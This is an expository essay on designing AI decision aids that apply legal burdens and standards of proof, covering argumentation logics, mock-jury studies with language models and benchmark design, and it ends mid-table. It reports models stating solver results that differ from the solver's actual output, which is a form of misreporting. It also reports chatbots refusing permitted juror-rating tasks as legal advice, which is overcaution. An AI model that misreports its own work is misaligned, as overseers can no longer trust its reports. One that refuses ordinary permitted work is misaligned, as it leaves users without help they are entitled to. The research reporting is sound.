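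Earlier programs handled missing information even worse. In China, a crime has four elements: a person who can be held responsible, a protected interest, harmful conduct, and a guilty state of mind. In *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, An, Huang and colleagues (2022) deleted every sentence about one element from 685 criminal cases and ran five charge-prediction programs on the remaining text. The programs should have answered "innocent", but they kept the original charge in 57% to 71% of cases when the conduct was missing, and in 77% to 92% when the information about the person was missing. The two most accurate programs changed their answers least.

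Some of this persistence is defensible. If a man held a knife to a shopkeeper and emptied the till, he presumably meant to, even if the sentence about his intentions is removed. Another result is harder to defend. An and colleagues added a weapon to cases of forcible seizure, which should have turned them into robbery. One program, BERT, kept the old charge in 14.5% of cases when the weapon was a knife, but in 88% when it was a baton. It had apparently learned to associate robbery with knives rather than with weapons in general. The training data consisted almost entirely of cases that ended in a charge, so it did little to train the programs to check for a missing element. These were small text classifiers, much weaker than today's models.

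Newer models, at least the cheaper ones, still commit to an answer too readily. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from an American judgment and asked which of several holdings the court was citing. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items, even though the prompt offered "none of these" as an option. The models ran on low reasoning settings, and the task concerned legal authority rather than facts, so a stronger model might do better on a case file.

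Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it chose "none" in 26% of the items that did have a correct holding. When he accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, while unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A designer could do the same with findings of fact, but the program should refer disagreements to the official rather than treat the fact as unproven and apply the burden, because two models can disagree about a fact that the evidence clearly proves.

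Sometimes evidence is missing only because nobody has asked for it. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three advanced models requests for legal advice that left out essential facts from Chinese civil cases. The models explicitly pointed out the gap 4.2% to 7.3% of the time and predicted the verdict anyway 34% to 41% of the time. Instructions help somewhat. When the prompt told models to ask a question if an important fact was missing, the best of ten models, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. When the prompt required a question, Claude Opus 5 asked a relevant and answerable one within two rounds in 74% of cases.

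An aid should therefore call a claim "unproven" only at the end of the inquiry. If the borrower says he withdrew the cash that afternoon, the aid should suggest asking for his bank statement before applying the burden of proof. Asylum officials have a duty to make such inquiries.

A model can also be too cautious. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), which trains models to leave an investigation open until the evidence is sufficient, includes the case of an aircraft engine that lost power after the pilot switched fuel tanks. The official finding was that somebody had accidentally turned on an unguarded valve and starved the engine of fuel. Two of the three models shown left the case open, one after misreading a test of the valve and the other despite reading it correctly. An aid that cautious would leave nearly every case to be decided by the burden of proof, and whoever carried the burden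 would nearly always lose.

### Adding a burden to a medical claim

The other half of the design is the rule applied to the findings. Researchers in law and computer science were working on such rules long before language models could read a case file. Calegari and Sartor (2020) give an example in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*. A patient was harmed during treatment. Under the law they assume, a doctor is liable unless she shows that she was not negligent, and a doctor who followed the medical guidelines was not negligent. The evidence conflicts on whether this doctor followed them.

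The model contains three chains of argument:

- The doctor did not follow the guidelines, so she was negligent.
- The doctor followed the guidelines, so she was not negligent, so she is not liable.
- The patient suffered harm, so the doctor is liable.

The second chain beats the third if it stands, because a lack of negligence is an exception to the rule about harm.

In the first stage, the program doesn't apply burdens of proof. It accepts an argument if it has rejected every argument that attacks it, rejects an argument if it has accepted at least one attacker, and leaves the rest undecided. The two claims about the guidelines attack each other and neither is stronger, so both stay undecided, as do the two claims about negligence that rest on them. Since the doctor's defence might succeed, the program also leaves her liability undecided. It accepts only that the patient suffered harm.

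In the second stage, the program returns to the undecided arguments and applies the burden, which requires the doctor to prove that she was not negligent. An argument that carries a burden fails unless it beats every rival that has not been rejected and every step it relies on is accepted. Her argument meets neither condition, so the program rejects it and accepts that she was negligent. The program also rejects her defence to liability, which depended on the rejected claim. The argument from harm then has no remaining rival, so the program finds her liable.

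If the patient had to prove negligence instead, the same definitions would produce the opposite result from the same evidence.

| Claim | Before any burden | Doctor must disprove negligence | Patient must prove negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient suffered harm | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The doctor broke the guidelines | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The doctor was negligent | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
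| The doctor is liable | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

The requirement about the underlying steps matters when a party's evidence is in doubt. Suppose a prosecutor has to disprove self-defence and relies on a single witness, whose reliability nobody can determine. The prosecutor fails, even if the testimony would be convincing from a reliable witness.

Each side can also bear the burden of proof on a different issue within one claim. The patient may bear it on liability as a whole while the doctor bears it on negligence. The program then decides negligence first and uses the result to decide liability, so the patient doesn't lose merely because negligence was uncertain. The model has no standards of proof, though Calegari and Sartor note that others could add them. For now, whoever makes the findings has to apply the standard.

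### Conditions and exceptions

Calegari and Sartor combined two older approaches, one of which is Carneades, a model of argument that Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton published in 2007. It gives each statement its own standard of proof and sorts the premises of an argument by who has to support them. The side that makes the argument must support its ordinary premises. Other premises hold until somebody questions them, and an exception needs enough support to defeat the argument. Whether a party has met a burden depends on which of the supporting statements are acceptable.

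Prakken and Sartor take the other approach in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, adding a tactical burden to the burdens of production and persuasion. A party bears the tactical burden when she would lose on the evidence so far and so, in practice, needs to offer more. Once the neighbour has testified about the envelope, this burden falls on the lender, although the borrower must still prove repayment. The tactical burden can shift several times during a hearing, while the burden of persuasion matters only at the end. A judge who writes that "the burden shifted" to the lender may mean only the tactical burden.

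PROLEG, a programming language that Ken Satoh and colleagues developed, encodes burdens more simply. It follows a theory that Japanese judges worked out over decades for deciding civil cases in which some facts remain unproved. As Satoh, in *PROLEG*, explains, a program consists of general rules and exceptions. The loan needs one of each:

```
must_pay ⇐ loan_agreed, money_handed_over
exception(must_pay, repaid)
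```

Fact-finding comes first, and only the facts that a party has established go into the program, which treats everything else as false. If nobody can tell whether the borrower repaid, "repaid" is left out of the program, the exception fails, and the borrower must pay. If nobody can tell whether the lender handed over the money, a condition fails and the lender loses. These two lines contain no explicit burden rule, but the lender has to prove whatever appears as a condition and the borrower whatever appears as an exception, much as in Article 1353 of the French Civil Code. According to a project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, PROLEG's reasoning matched that of lawyers on various questions from a textbook on the theory.

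Nguyen and Satoh (2026), in *PYTHEN*, moved the idea into Python, which far more developers know. Their program also treats a claim as false if no fact or rule supports it. It checks the exceptions first, which can save time and normally doesn't change the result. But they note that the order can matter in criminal law, because a finding that an act was unlawful has a legal meaning of its own.

Treating everything unproved as false is efficient, but the program can then no longer distinguish a borrower whom the judge disbelieved from one whose evidence was evenly balanced. A decision aid should therefore keep the model's original findings next to the program's version of them.

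Some rules require more than three findings. For example, "unproven" covers both nearly balanced evidence and a lack of evidence, which the model would have to report separately under the veterans' rule.

### Results from combined systems

By 2023, *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* had described using a language model to extract the facts and PROLEG to apply the law. Several systems now work roughly like this. *Legal2LogicICL* (2026) improves the first step by choosing better worked examples for the prompt, and reports more accurate and stable translations of cases into PROLEG facts for both open and closed models. *LOGicalThought* (2025) joins a language model to a logical reasoner. It outperformed the strongest alternative by up to 13.2% on "if–then" reasoning but by at most 5.5% on rules with exceptions, which matter most for burdens of proof.

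*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives a reason not to have the model apply such rules itself. It tests rules of the form "A holds unless B applies, unless C overrides B" and identifies these chains as a point where leading models fail. Presumptions often have this form. For example, a returned IOU is presumed to mean that the borrower repaid, unless the lender had another reason to return it. If the judge rejects the lender's explanation, the presumption stands. The paper proposes translating the chain into formulas for a solver.

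Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, tested the separation of fact-finding from legal rules on Dutch bankruptcy law. When a company goes bankrupt, the official who takes over its affairs can cancel earlier deals that harmed its creditors, such as a director selling himself the company car. The official must show, among other things, that the company knew or should have known about the harm. For certain deals in the year before bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless the other side rebuts it. The researchers wrote these rules by hand in Catala, a programming language for legislation, and had language models supply the dates and the answers to yes-or-no questions, with or without court judgments in similar cases to consult.

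The test covered three models and ten cases, mostly ones that a law journal had published because they were interesting. The system reached the court's result in six or seven, depending on the model and on how many past judgments it consulted. The models scored fairly well on whether a deal was voluntary and whether it harmed creditors, between 0.75 and 0.89 where 1 is perfect, but only between 0.10 and 0.25 on knowledge and its presumptions. Ten cases are far too few to give a reliable error rate, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. Past judgments made little difference to the scores, though they gave the models something concrete to cite.

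In one of the cases, all three models found it unproven that the debtor knew about the harm, so the rules let the deal stand. The court had cancelled the deal, treating the knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it. Boven and colleagues note that this was hard to infer from what the models had read. The models may have been right that the evidence was thin, but in a civil case nobody has to prove a fact that the other side admits or fails to dispute. The model therefore needs a fourth finding, "undisputed". Without it, a program can apply the burden of proof to a fact that needed no proof.

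In the same case, the rules did catch one mistake. One model relied on the presumption because it placed a 2005 deal within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The program compared the dates and did not apply the presumption, but the error remained in the model's written explanation, so an official would have read an explanation that contradicted the calculation behind the result. Designers can avoid this by producing the explanation last, from the final findings and the rules the program used.

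### Errors in the findings and in the choice of issues

The main advantage of a separate rule is that people can check it completely. Four disputed facts with three possible findings each give 81 combinations, and a lawyer could read the outcome of every one in an afternoon. Nobody can check a prompt this way. If a court changes the rule, the designer can edit the program without changing the model. When an outcome looks wrong, a reviewer can see whether a finding or the rule is at fault. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) argues similarly for having a solver check legal conclusions, because this leaves disputable interpretations open to inspection.

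However, the program has to actually run. In the tests on non-disclosure agreements, Wang and colleagues also asked models to apply the logic and report the solver's answer. In 15.3% of cases for the best model and 52.5% for the worst, the reported answer differed from the one the solver gave when it was run. A prompt that tells a model to "make findings, then apply the burden rule" may therefore produce text in the right format even if the model didn't use the rule to reach its answer.

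The same study also provides a counterargument, since all five models were more accurate when they reasoned over the formulas themselves than when the solver did it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83.0% on its own and 74.5% with the solver. Many of the solver's failures came from the translation, because the models had to write the formulas and the code, and some of the code never ran. A burden rule doesn't need this step, because a person can write it once and use it for thousands of cases. But if a model's findings omit something everyone takes for granted, a rigid program will make a mistake that a more flexible reader would have avoided.

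So the design shifts most of the risk to the findings. If the model marks repayment as "proved" because friends usually repay each other, the program will apply the burden rule correctly and still rule for the wrong person. An appeal may not help much, because courts such as the one in *Bufkin* defer to findings of fact. The result may also look more reliable than it is because a formal program produced part of it.

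If an applicant's benefit claim fails because she has no job, a mistaken finding about where she lives doesn't change the result. Knowing which findings could change the result would let an official check those first. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the design as a formula, trained a small model to identify evidence that could change the decision. It was right 68% of the time on their test cases, compared with 59% for always answering that the evidence couldn't change the decision. A program that has all the findings can do part of this job without a model, by changing one finding at a time and checking whether the outcome changes.

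The choice of issues is harder to check. Somebody has to decide which legal rules the case might involve before anyone can make a finding. If the model misses the lender's return of the IOU, it won't report the basic fact and the presumption will never apply, but the record will still look complete. In a narrow field, a designer can reduce this risk by requiring an answer to every question on the sheet, including "Did the lender return a signed document?", but this only covers issues the designer thought of. The sheet may not cover a borrower's argument that he was sixteen when he took the loan, so the aid needs a way to pass such points to a person.

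### Presuming a fact without asserting it

Keeping the two separate also lets an aid apply a burden rule without misstating what anyone knows. Calegari and Sartor give two versions of the result in the medical case. In the first, shown in the table, the program accepts that the doctor was negligent but leaves undecided whether she followed the guidelines. In the second, it works backwards from negligence and accepts that she broke them.

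The program accepted that the doctor was negligent because she failed to prove otherwise, and the evidence about the guidelines had not changed. Adding a finding that she broke them, as the second version does, would be the same kind of unsupported assumption that models make when they read contracts. The second version still has some appeal, because a judgment of negligence seems to need an account of what she did wrong, and it looks odd to accept a conclusion while remaining unsure of its premise.

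The criminal example shows the danger more clearly. A woman shot a burglar in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. The prosecutor has to disprove self-defence and can't, so she is acquitted. In the second version, the program also accepts that the dead man threatened her with a gun, which nobody has established and his family might dispute.

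The extra finding can also cause an error in a later case. Suppose a professional body brings disciplinary proceedings against the doctor and has to prove that she broke the guidelines. An aid that stored "the doctor broke the guidelines" from the first case may treat the point as already proved, whereas storing "unproven" would leave the professional body to prove it.

Published specifications for model behaviour seem to allow presumptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, and it doesn't treat an answer as a lie when the context makes clear that the answer assumes a particular framework. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users and should be open about uncertainty that matters. An aid that writes "for the purposes of this claim, the doctor counts as negligent" would satisfy both on a natural reading.

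The official knows that a draft applies a burden of proof, but a future employer who sees only one sentence of it may not. To that employer, "The doctor was negligent" reads as a report of what happened. "The doctor has not shown that she took proper care, so the law treats her as negligent" is longer, but it remains accurate if somebody copies it into another file.

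## What models do when told the standard of proof

In the simplest decision aid, the designer writes the burden and standard of proof into the prompt, for example "The borrower must prove on the balance of probabilities that he repaid", instead of coding a threshold or a separate burden rule. The model then reads the case file and names the winner. This works only if the instruction affects what the model decides. Judges rely on jury instructions in the same way, and researchers have been testing how people respond to them for about fifty years.

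### How people respond to the wording

In experiments published in 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave psychology students a summary of a civil trial and asked whether the plaintiff should win. Some students read the standard of proof in ordinary legal wording. Others read it as a number: 51% for preponderance of the evidence, 71% for clear and convincing evidence (an American standard between the civil and criminal ones) and 91% for beyond reasonable doubt. Plaintiffs won less often as the standard rose when it was given as a number, but with the legal wording, the differences between standards were small enough to be due to chance.

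Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, suggests that numbers are clearer because everyone knows the scale runs from 0 to 100%. It also reports that combining the legal wording with a number worked, whereas the 1985 article reported that it did not. So it is unclear whether adding a number to the legal phrase would be enough.

Jurors may respond weakly to the legal wording because they misunderstand it. Schwartz and Seaman (2013), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, describe a 1971 survey in which the median judge thought that preponderance of the evidence required a probability of 54%, and the median juror 75%. The medians for beyond reasonable doubt were 88% for judges and 86% for jurors, so the gap between the two standards was 34 points for judges and only 11 for jurors. In a later survey of 68 people who had just sat on civil juries in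 Wyoming, 38% were fairly or very sure that the plaintiff had to prove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. A language model learns from text by both lawyers and laypeople, so it could have picked up either meaning.

Changing the wording of a standard can also affect verdicts more than changing the standard itself. In the early 1970s, researchers at the London School of Economics played a recorded rape trial to mock juries. They told some juries that they could convict if guilt was more likely than not. They told others that they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, meaning a doubt for which they could give reasons, and these juries convicted only slightly less often. A third group heard the same standard worded differently, that they must feel "sure and certain" of guilt, and convicted much less often.

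Schwartz and Seaman ran an experiment on 500 American adults. Everyone read about the same fictional dispute over a golf-ball patent, in which the challenger had to prove that the invention was obvious and the patent therefore invalid. Only the instruction on the standard of proof varied.

| Instruction | Found the patent invalid |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 27.1% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 38.3% |
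| Clear and convincing evidence, plus a sentence saying that the burden is "more easily satisfied" when the patent office had not considered the key evidence | 43.6% |

The lower standard produced more findings against the patent, as it should. But the extra sentence eliminated the effect of the higher standard (the gap between 38.3% and 43.6% could be chance). In 2011, the US Supreme Court approved guidance of this kind while refusing to lower the standard itself. The guidance was meant to help jurors weigh new evidence, but the participants seem to have taken it as permission to demand less proof. Two variations on the sentence, tested on another 603 people, made no detectable difference.

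Prompts for decision aids contain many such sentences. A designer might add "bear in mind that applicants often lack documents" to help a model weigh an asylum file, and lower the standard of proof without noticing.

The human results are also unstable. A pilot with 150 new law students found no effect of the instructions. When Schwartz and Seaman gave the "more easily satisfied" instruction to new participants four months later, 32.8% found the patent invalid, down from 43.6%. They warn against comparing the two rounds because the participants came from different groups. Still, that 11-point drop, with identical wording, is as large as the effect of changing the standard. Anyone who tests a model needs enough repetitions to distinguish the effect of changing the standard from the variation that occurs with identical wording.

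### Models on the jury

Most experiments on models repeat a study of mock jurors with a model in the jurors' place. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial that included instructions to the jury. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the accused's race and job, the number of accusers, and how many years passed before anyone reported him. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, gave a total of 2,304 responses. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at about 64%, compared with 59% for the people in the original study. But the models convicted in only 21% of their responses, while the people convicted in 49%.

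Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required stronger proof. In some responses, the models wrote that a not guilty verdict reflected the strict standard and did not mean that the accused was innocent.

If estimates of guilt follow a bell curve and each juror convicts above some fixed cut-off, the conviction rates imply a rough cut-off of 59% for the people and between 70% and 75% for the models. The models were stricter than the people, but their cut-off was still well below the 88% that the median judge had in mind, so by that standard they convicted too easily.

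The 21% also combines results from models that behaved very differently. Claude's estimates hardly moved from 62%, whichever version it read, and it almost never convicted. In two of the regressions, its odds of convicting were only 1% or 2% of o1-preview's. At 62%, acquittal is the right result in a criminal trial. But if the accuser sued the same man for damages on the same evidence, she would have to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, and 62% should be enough. Sun and colleagues didn't ask Claude about a civil claim, so we can't tell from its acquittals whether it was applying the criminal standard or would avoid finding against an accused person under any standard.

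The other two models did respond to the case. Across all three, the odds of conviction were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. Some of the other effects are harder to defend. Under the same standard of proof, the odds were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and 1.25 times as high for a dentist as for a landscaper.

GPT-4o convicted even less often in a study of gun evidence, where 9.4% of its 5,600 verdicts were guilty. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, gave it a case in which an expert had compared a bullet from the crime scene with the defendant's gun. They worded the expert's conclusion in seven ways, from "inconclusive" to a flat statement that this gun fired the bullet. They tested each wording with and without a cross-examination, and with and without a 2016 report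 in which the US president's science advisers concluded that the method lacked a sound scientific foundation. They ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times.

In five of the seven wordings, the expert said that the bullet matched. Even if all the convictions came from those five, the model convicted in only about 13% of those cases. The expert's wording changed the verdicts in sensible ways, and cross-examination lowered the estimates of guilt. The science report made the model more cautious about every kind of match. By contrast, any declaration of a match raised the conviction rate among people in the original study, and the phrasing of the match made little difference.

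That is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o can weigh an expert's claim, but much weaker evidence that it applied the criminal standard, because every prompt described the same kind of criminal case and only the evidence changed. A low conviction rate may be correct, since the science advisers thought little of the method.

A model may also acquit because it underrates the evidence. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate from 0 to 10 how incriminating a confession was in scenarios drawn from US Supreme Court cases. They then asked three models to answer as jurors who matched the participants in sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

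| Rater | Average distance from the human ratings | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with their own group's average | 2.03 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | Not given here |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 0.81 too high on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 2.34 too low on average |

If people rate a confession at 7, errors of that size would put Claude at about 4.7 and Gemini at about 7.8. Two models could then apply the same standard of proof and reach opposite verdicts. The results show that models can differ a great deal before they apply the standard of proof, even though the average person's rating isn't the correct answer and no decision aid needs to imitate a particular juror.

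In early trials, some of the chatbots refused to rate the evidence as a juror because they treated this as legal advice. Their caution probably comes from the developers' rules about sensitive topics, not from the law of evidence. In a criminal case it happens to favour the accused, as the burden of proof does. But in the dispute over the 1,000 euros, a model that tends not to find against defendants would wrongly let the borrower keep the money when repayment is unproven.

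### The order of the evidence

A model that follows a standard of proof should reach the same result whichever side's evidence it reads first. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, using six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one passage pointing to guilt and one pointing to innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half the trials they also gave an interim rating after the first passage. The human figures used for comparison come from an earlier experiment with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

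| Who gave the final rating | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no interim rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, after an interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, no interim rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, after an interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, no interim rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, after an interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

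The passage that came last counted for more. Order affected GPT-5.2 much less than GPT-4o, and less than the people, but it still had some effect. Giving an interim rating strengthened the effect for both models when the incriminating passage came last. GPT-4o's final ratings rose after an interim rating in either order, although the interim rating added no information about the case.

Bessis and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the case. For GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully reliably reduced the order effect, by about 0.3 points, or roughly a fifth. The effect remained under every prompt. Across both models, the changes had limited and inconsistent results.

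None of the prompts stated a standard of proof or asked for a verdict. They also required models to answer with only a number, so a model that reasons through the file in writing first might do better. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the improvement since GPT-4o suggests that the problem may be smaller still in the best models of late 2026.

The direction of the effect may depend on the task. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports "sticky early impressions" among simulated jurors who read defendants' emotional statements, and finds that these statements could help or hurt the defendant. A designer therefore can't cancel the effect by always putting the defence last. Running each file in both orders and telling the official if the result changes is safer. The official should also know if the system scored the file on arrival, because an early score that stays in the prompt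 acts as an interim rating.

### Changing only the threshold

All these experiments on models kept the standard of proof the same and changed something else. A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that gave a model the same legal file each time and varied only the standard or burden of proof. The closest work comes from outside law.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields. In one field, the model read a patient's details and decided whether to recommend a test for chronic kidney disease. Some prompts stated a threshold, such as testing anyone with a probability of disease above 33%. Others said how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, or described the decision as a bet. The researchers matched the numbers so that a consistent decision-maker would decide the same way under all three.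 A 33% threshold, for example, corresponded to a missed case being twice as bad as a needless test, and to a bet at 2 to 1.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single underlying probability, then used that probability to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models came close to acting on a fixed threshold, and rewording the decision affected them much less than it affected weaker models. Their stated probabilities also predicted their decisions fairly well.

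This result is more encouraging than that of the quiz described earlier, in which models kept answering however heavy the penalty for a mistake. It may matter that in the quiz a model had to judge whether its own answer was right, while the kidney test depended on a fact about somebody else. A disputed repayment is more like the kidney test in this respect.

Smaller models do worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, the model estimated the probability that a student who had failed every course in his first year would drop out, then decided whether to offer him support. Unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have offered support whenever its estimate was above about 9%. Other versions kept the student's record the same and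 changed the costs, which moved the threshold as high as 91%.

The small models often chose an action that did not follow from the probability they had just stated. They also changed the probability itself once the prompt mentioned costs, even though the evidence was the same. A juror making the first mistake would put the probability of guilt at 60% and convict anyway. A juror making the second would lower the estimate from 80% to 50% after reading the words "beyond reasonable doubt".

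That lower estimate is easy to miss because acquittal is the right verdict at either figure. But if the victim later sues for damages and the aid reuses its estimate, she loses a case she would have won at 80%, because 50% is only a tie. A tester should record the probability as well as the verdict, and check that changing the standard of proof doesn't change the probability.

Small models matter here because some offices can't send confidential files to an outside company and must run a model on their own computers. Yamin and colleagues found that training on examples of consistent decisions helped a good deal, often even in fields and wordings that the training left out.

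In the patent experiment, only 25 of the 500 participants gave a verdict inconsistent with their own stated probability, for instance by finding the patent invalid while putting the chance that it was obvious at 40% or less. That rate is a useful benchmark for models. Sun and colleagues collected a probability and a verdict in every response, so somebody could run the same check on the models they tested.

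A model's answers can look consistent even when its decisions draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's actions help predict the truth after accounting for its stated probability. Suppose a model puts guilt at 70% for each of 100 defendants and convicts 60 of them, and those 60 turn out to be guilty far more often than the other 40. The model was evidently acting on something that its 70% left out. A program that compared the stated probability with a threshold would treat all 100 alike and lose that information.

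None of this work used legal language. A model that can act on "above 91%" may treat "beyond reasonable doubt" as a different percentage, just as jurors have read the civil standard, which is just over 50%, as 75%. A designer could find the model's percentage by running the same files with the legal phrase and then with a range of percentages, to see which one gives the same verdicts. If "balance of probabilities" behaves like 75%, a borrower whose evidence makes repayment 60% likely will lose a case he should have won. The designer could then write "more likely than not, even if only slightly" into the prompt and run the files again.

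## Building a test of whether the rule is followed

A designer who rewords a prompt and runs the files again needs to know which results are right. A decision aid can match the recorded outcomes of old cases very well without ever applying a burden of proof, so counting matches is not enough, even though courts and agencies have decided millions of cases that a tester could use.

### Problems with past outcomes

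Few cases are close enough for the burden of proof to matter. Suppose 10 of 200 past loan disputes were evenly balanced. An aid that always picks the more likely story, and guesses when both are equally likely, could get the other 190 right and about half of the 10, for a score of about 97.5%.

Real records can be even more lopsided. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) collects 12,375 decisions by the US office that hears appeals over employment-based immigration petitions, such as those from people who claim extraordinary ability in their field. The office dismissed or rejected 83.8% of the cases, so a program that always answered "dismissed" would be right that often.

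The dataset is more promising as material for a test. It breaks the decisions into 45,290 findings on whether a petitioner met a requirement, so testers could ask an aid for one finding at a time. It also contains about 9,000 passages in which the office criticised the official who first handled the petition, for example for demanding evidence that the rules don't require. Testers could build files around those mistakes. The legal test for one type of petition changed in December 2016, so they could also check whether an aid applies the legal test in its instructions or the one that appeared more often in its training data.

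It is less useful for burdens of proof. A finding of "not met" covers both evidence that disproved the point and evidence that fell short of proving it. The petitioner also has to prove every requirement, so the burden never shifts. Testers also have to remove the opening paragraph from modern decisions, because it states the outcome.

Another difficulty is that a different judge might have decided the same case differently. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) estimates how often this happens in US asylum cases. Only one judge decides each case, so Auerbach and Sobel compared that judge with colleagues who were in court on the same day and could have received the case. Using 92,218 applications filed between 2007 and 2014, they estimate that two such judges would agree on whether to grant asylum in about 78% of cases. The estimate assumes that the evidence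 missing from the court's database matters as much to judges as the facts in it, such as nationality and language. Without an assumption of this kind, the figure could be anywhere from 62.7% to 88.4%.

Auerbach and Sobel see this as good news. Earlier researchers had called the system "refugee roulette", partly because the share of Chinese applicants who won asylum in Los Angeles ranged from 9% to 81% depending on the judge. Auerbach and Sobel reply that these rates don't measure how often judges would disagree about the same case. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. They found limited differences between judges in most courts, and a few outliers in New York.

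Still, with 78% agreement, even the best aid can't score very high on a test that uses recorded outcomes. Suppose an aid always sides with most judges. If about seven in eight judges would agree on each case, the aid will match the recorded outcome about 88% of the time. If judges are instead unanimous on some cases and evenly split on the rest, it will match only 78% of the time. An aid that scores 85% might therefore be doing as well as possible on this test, or it might be making real mistakes.

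Agreement doesn't show that judges are right, either. It was highest in the courts that granted asylum least often, such as Atlanta, where fewer than 2% of applicants won. If every judge in a court demanded too much proof, they would agree with one another, and an aid that copied them would score well. The outcomes are also crude, because Auerbach and Sobel counted everything except a grant as "not granted". They had good reasons to do so, but judges denied only 10.3% of applications. About 60% ended in some other way, such as withdrawal or abandonment, which doesn't show whether the evidence fell short.

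The case descriptions are also a problem, because judges write them after deciding. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that the "facts" in a judgment are those the judge settled on, usually at the same time as the outcome. A judge who writes that the claimant "failed to establish" something has already applied the burden of proof, so a model only has to read the sentence and doesn't have to apply the burden itself.

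*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. A language model had written the case summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome, but human readers still found hints of the result in 25.6% of the claims they checked. The researchers then trained a simple program only on 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give the result away, such as "respondents failed to". It predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who specialised in employment law and read the same summaries.

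Removing those phrases before training barely reduced performance. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that the summaries also contain legitimate clues, but some of those clues may be further leaks. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed only 73% of the time on whether a phrase revealed the outcome.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The best-known legal benchmark is *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023). None of its 162 tasks concerns a burden of proof or a presumption. Only one covers the law of evidence, and it tests whether a model can identify hearsay.

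Guha and colleagues included only questions with objectively correct answers and left out those on which "reasonable minds may differ". Questions about the burden of proof would have qualified, because the rule determines who wins even when nobody can tell what happened. Disputed points of law have no such rule to settle them, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hard legal questions have no ground truth to test a model against.

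Newer benchmarks come closer. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which covers the work of Korean courts, includes a task that requires a model to describe each piece of evidence and explain what the party wants to prove with it. A model could do this perfectly and still fail to identify which party loses when the proof falls short.

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, with access to the state's training materials. They withheld one to four essential facts from 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". Four AI systems gave that answer only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

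The complete cases were just as important, because a test with only incomplete cases would have missed a drop in accuracy. With more detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 recognised 90% of the incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on the complete ones fell from 85% to 68%.

To test burdens of proof, Afane and colleagues' benchmark would also need to check whether a model can identify who loses once the inquiry is over.

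### The files a better test needs

A tester can write the missing files, or adapt real ones. For the loan, they might look like this:

| Type of file | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear for the borrower | A bank record shows that he transferred 1,000 euros to her, marked "loan repaid" | The borrower wins, whoever has the burden |
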